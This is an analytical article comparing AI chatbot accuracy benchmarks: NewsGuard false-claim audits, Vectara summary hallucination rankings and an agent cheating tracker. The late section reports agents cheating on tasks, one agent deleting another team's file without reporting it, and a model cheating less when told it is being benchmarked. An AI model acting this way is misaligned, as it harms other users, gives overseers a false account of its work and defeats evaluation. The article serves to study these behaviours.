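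NewsGuard sorts each response into one of three groups: the chatbot repeats the false claim, debunks it, or gives no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. That leaves 51% debunked in August 2024 and 65% in August 2025. The figures in the middle column come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

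| Average across chatbots | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The headline that false claims doubled omits a rise in debunking from 51% to 65%. Chatbots had previously declined to answer 31% of prompts, and about 14 of those percentage points became debunks and 17 became false claims. If a debunk earns one point and a false claim loses one, the average score per 100 prompts barely changed, from 33 to 30. If a false claim loses three points, the score fell from −3 to −40. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how much harm a repeated falsehood does. For wartime propaganda or a health scare, the heavier penalty seems closer to the actual harm.

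Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the figures to two changes. Developers had updated their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining, and had given them access to the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but web access also exposed them to fake news sites and social media posts. A chatbot that repeats a planted story is relying on bad evidence, unlike one that invents a birthday with no evidence at all. Repeating the story still counts as overconfident, since the chatbot could have declined to answer or warned that the source was doubtful.

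The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. The rate of false claims rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025 alone, nearly as much as over the whole year to August 2025. The chatbots can hardly have changed that much in a month. NewsGuard tests stories that are circulating at the time, so a month with more convincing falsehoods will give a higher rate. It also tested 11 chatbots in July but ten in August. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have reported a rise of two points. The fall in declined answers doesn't depend on the choice of month.

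NewsGuard first published results by company in its August 2025 audit. Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses and Gemini in 16.67%. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* lists 40% for ChatGPT and Meta, 46.67% for Perplexity and 56.67% for Inflection's Pi. The overall average implies a mean of about 35% for the other four chatbots.

All the company figures are multiples of 1/30, so each chatbot probably received 30 prompts. If so, ChatGPT's 40% would be 12 responses, with a margin of error of at least 17 percentage points either way, and Claude and Gemini would differ by only two responses. The gap between Claude's 3 responses and ChatGPT's 12 is harder to attribute to chance.

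Perplexity changed the most. It debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity had searched the web from the start, so the addition of web search can't explain its decline. Either the falsehoods it found online had become more common or more convincing, or the company had changed how the product weighs its sources.

NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. This rate is between those for July and August 2025, so it shows neither a recovery nor a further decline.

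In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but advised more caution with the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results. The questions were new and covered a narrower subject, so the result doesn't show a fall from January's 28%. It does suggest that letting chatbots answer questions about the news doesn't necessarily lead them to repeat propaganda.

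### Summaries of a supplied text

People also ask models to summarise documents. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a widely quoted ranking of models on this task. Each model summarises a set of articles, and a detection model checks each summary against its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the article does not support.

Like DeepSeek's claim for R1-0528, this has little to do with whether a model is overconfident. A model can even fail for adding correct information. If an article mentions a city's mayor without giving the mayor's name and the summary correctly supplies it, the detector should mark the name as unsupported.

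GPT-5's score on the original set of articles shows how little readers can learn from such a ranking. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* treated Vectara's result as a check on OpenAI's claims for GPT-5, and reported a hallucination rate of 1.4%, compared with 1.49% for GPT-4o. The set had about 1,000 articles, according to Plushcap, so the difference is about one summary. GPT-4.5, released a little over five months before GPT-5, scored slightly better than both.

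With the leading models so close together, Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, including longer and more complex texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance. It also changed the instructions for the summary. Rates on the new set are several times higher. CodingFleet, which copied the figures from Vectara's ranking in May 2026, lists 9.3% for GPT-5.5. That is more than six times GPT-5's 1.4% on the old set less than a year earlier, mainly because the articles are different.

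Even within the new set, the ranking is a poor measure of guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 8.6%, GPT-5.5 9.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 12.0%. Their order was reversed on AA-Omniscience, where Opus 4.7 guessed least and V4 Pro most. Small models often did well, possibly because a model that knows less has less to add to an article. GPT-5.4 Mini, at 5.5%, had a lower rate than GPT-5.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Opus 4.7.

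### Claims about finished work

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and notes that the margins of error are wide. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, also given as 4.1%, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Cheating bears on honesty because it leaves the user with a false picture of what the agent did. But the test doesn't measure confidence, since it records no stated confidence and an agent may cheat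 because it has correctly judged that it can't do the task properly. The rates may also be too low for models that recognise a test. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

### The gain OpenAI reported for GPT-5

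None of these tests reproduces the gain that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. The largest part of that gain was the drop in major errors from o3 to GPT-5-thinking. To confirm it, an outside test would have to give both models the same questions with search. Fan and colleagues tested no OpenAI model older than GPT-5, and they ran only GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with search. Gemini's search returned links that their judge could not open, and the open models had no built-in search.

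NewsGuard's audit comes closest to a before-and-after test of ChatGPT as people use it, and its result is the opposite of OpenAI's. NewsGuard (2025) names ChatGPT-5 as the version in its August 2025 audit, and The Decoder lists ChatGPT among the products whose accuracy had dropped sharply since August 2024. This doesn't refute OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI used a broad sample of ChatGPT prompts, few of which concern a story that a propaganda network is spreading that week. A model can make fewer mistakes on ordinary requests and still repeat more planted falsehoods, particularly if the earlier model would have declined to answer.

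Running o3 and GPT-5-thinking through HalluHard with search on would be a much fairer check. The judge would also need to record how often each model wrote that it could not find a source, because better searching alone could lower the failure rate.
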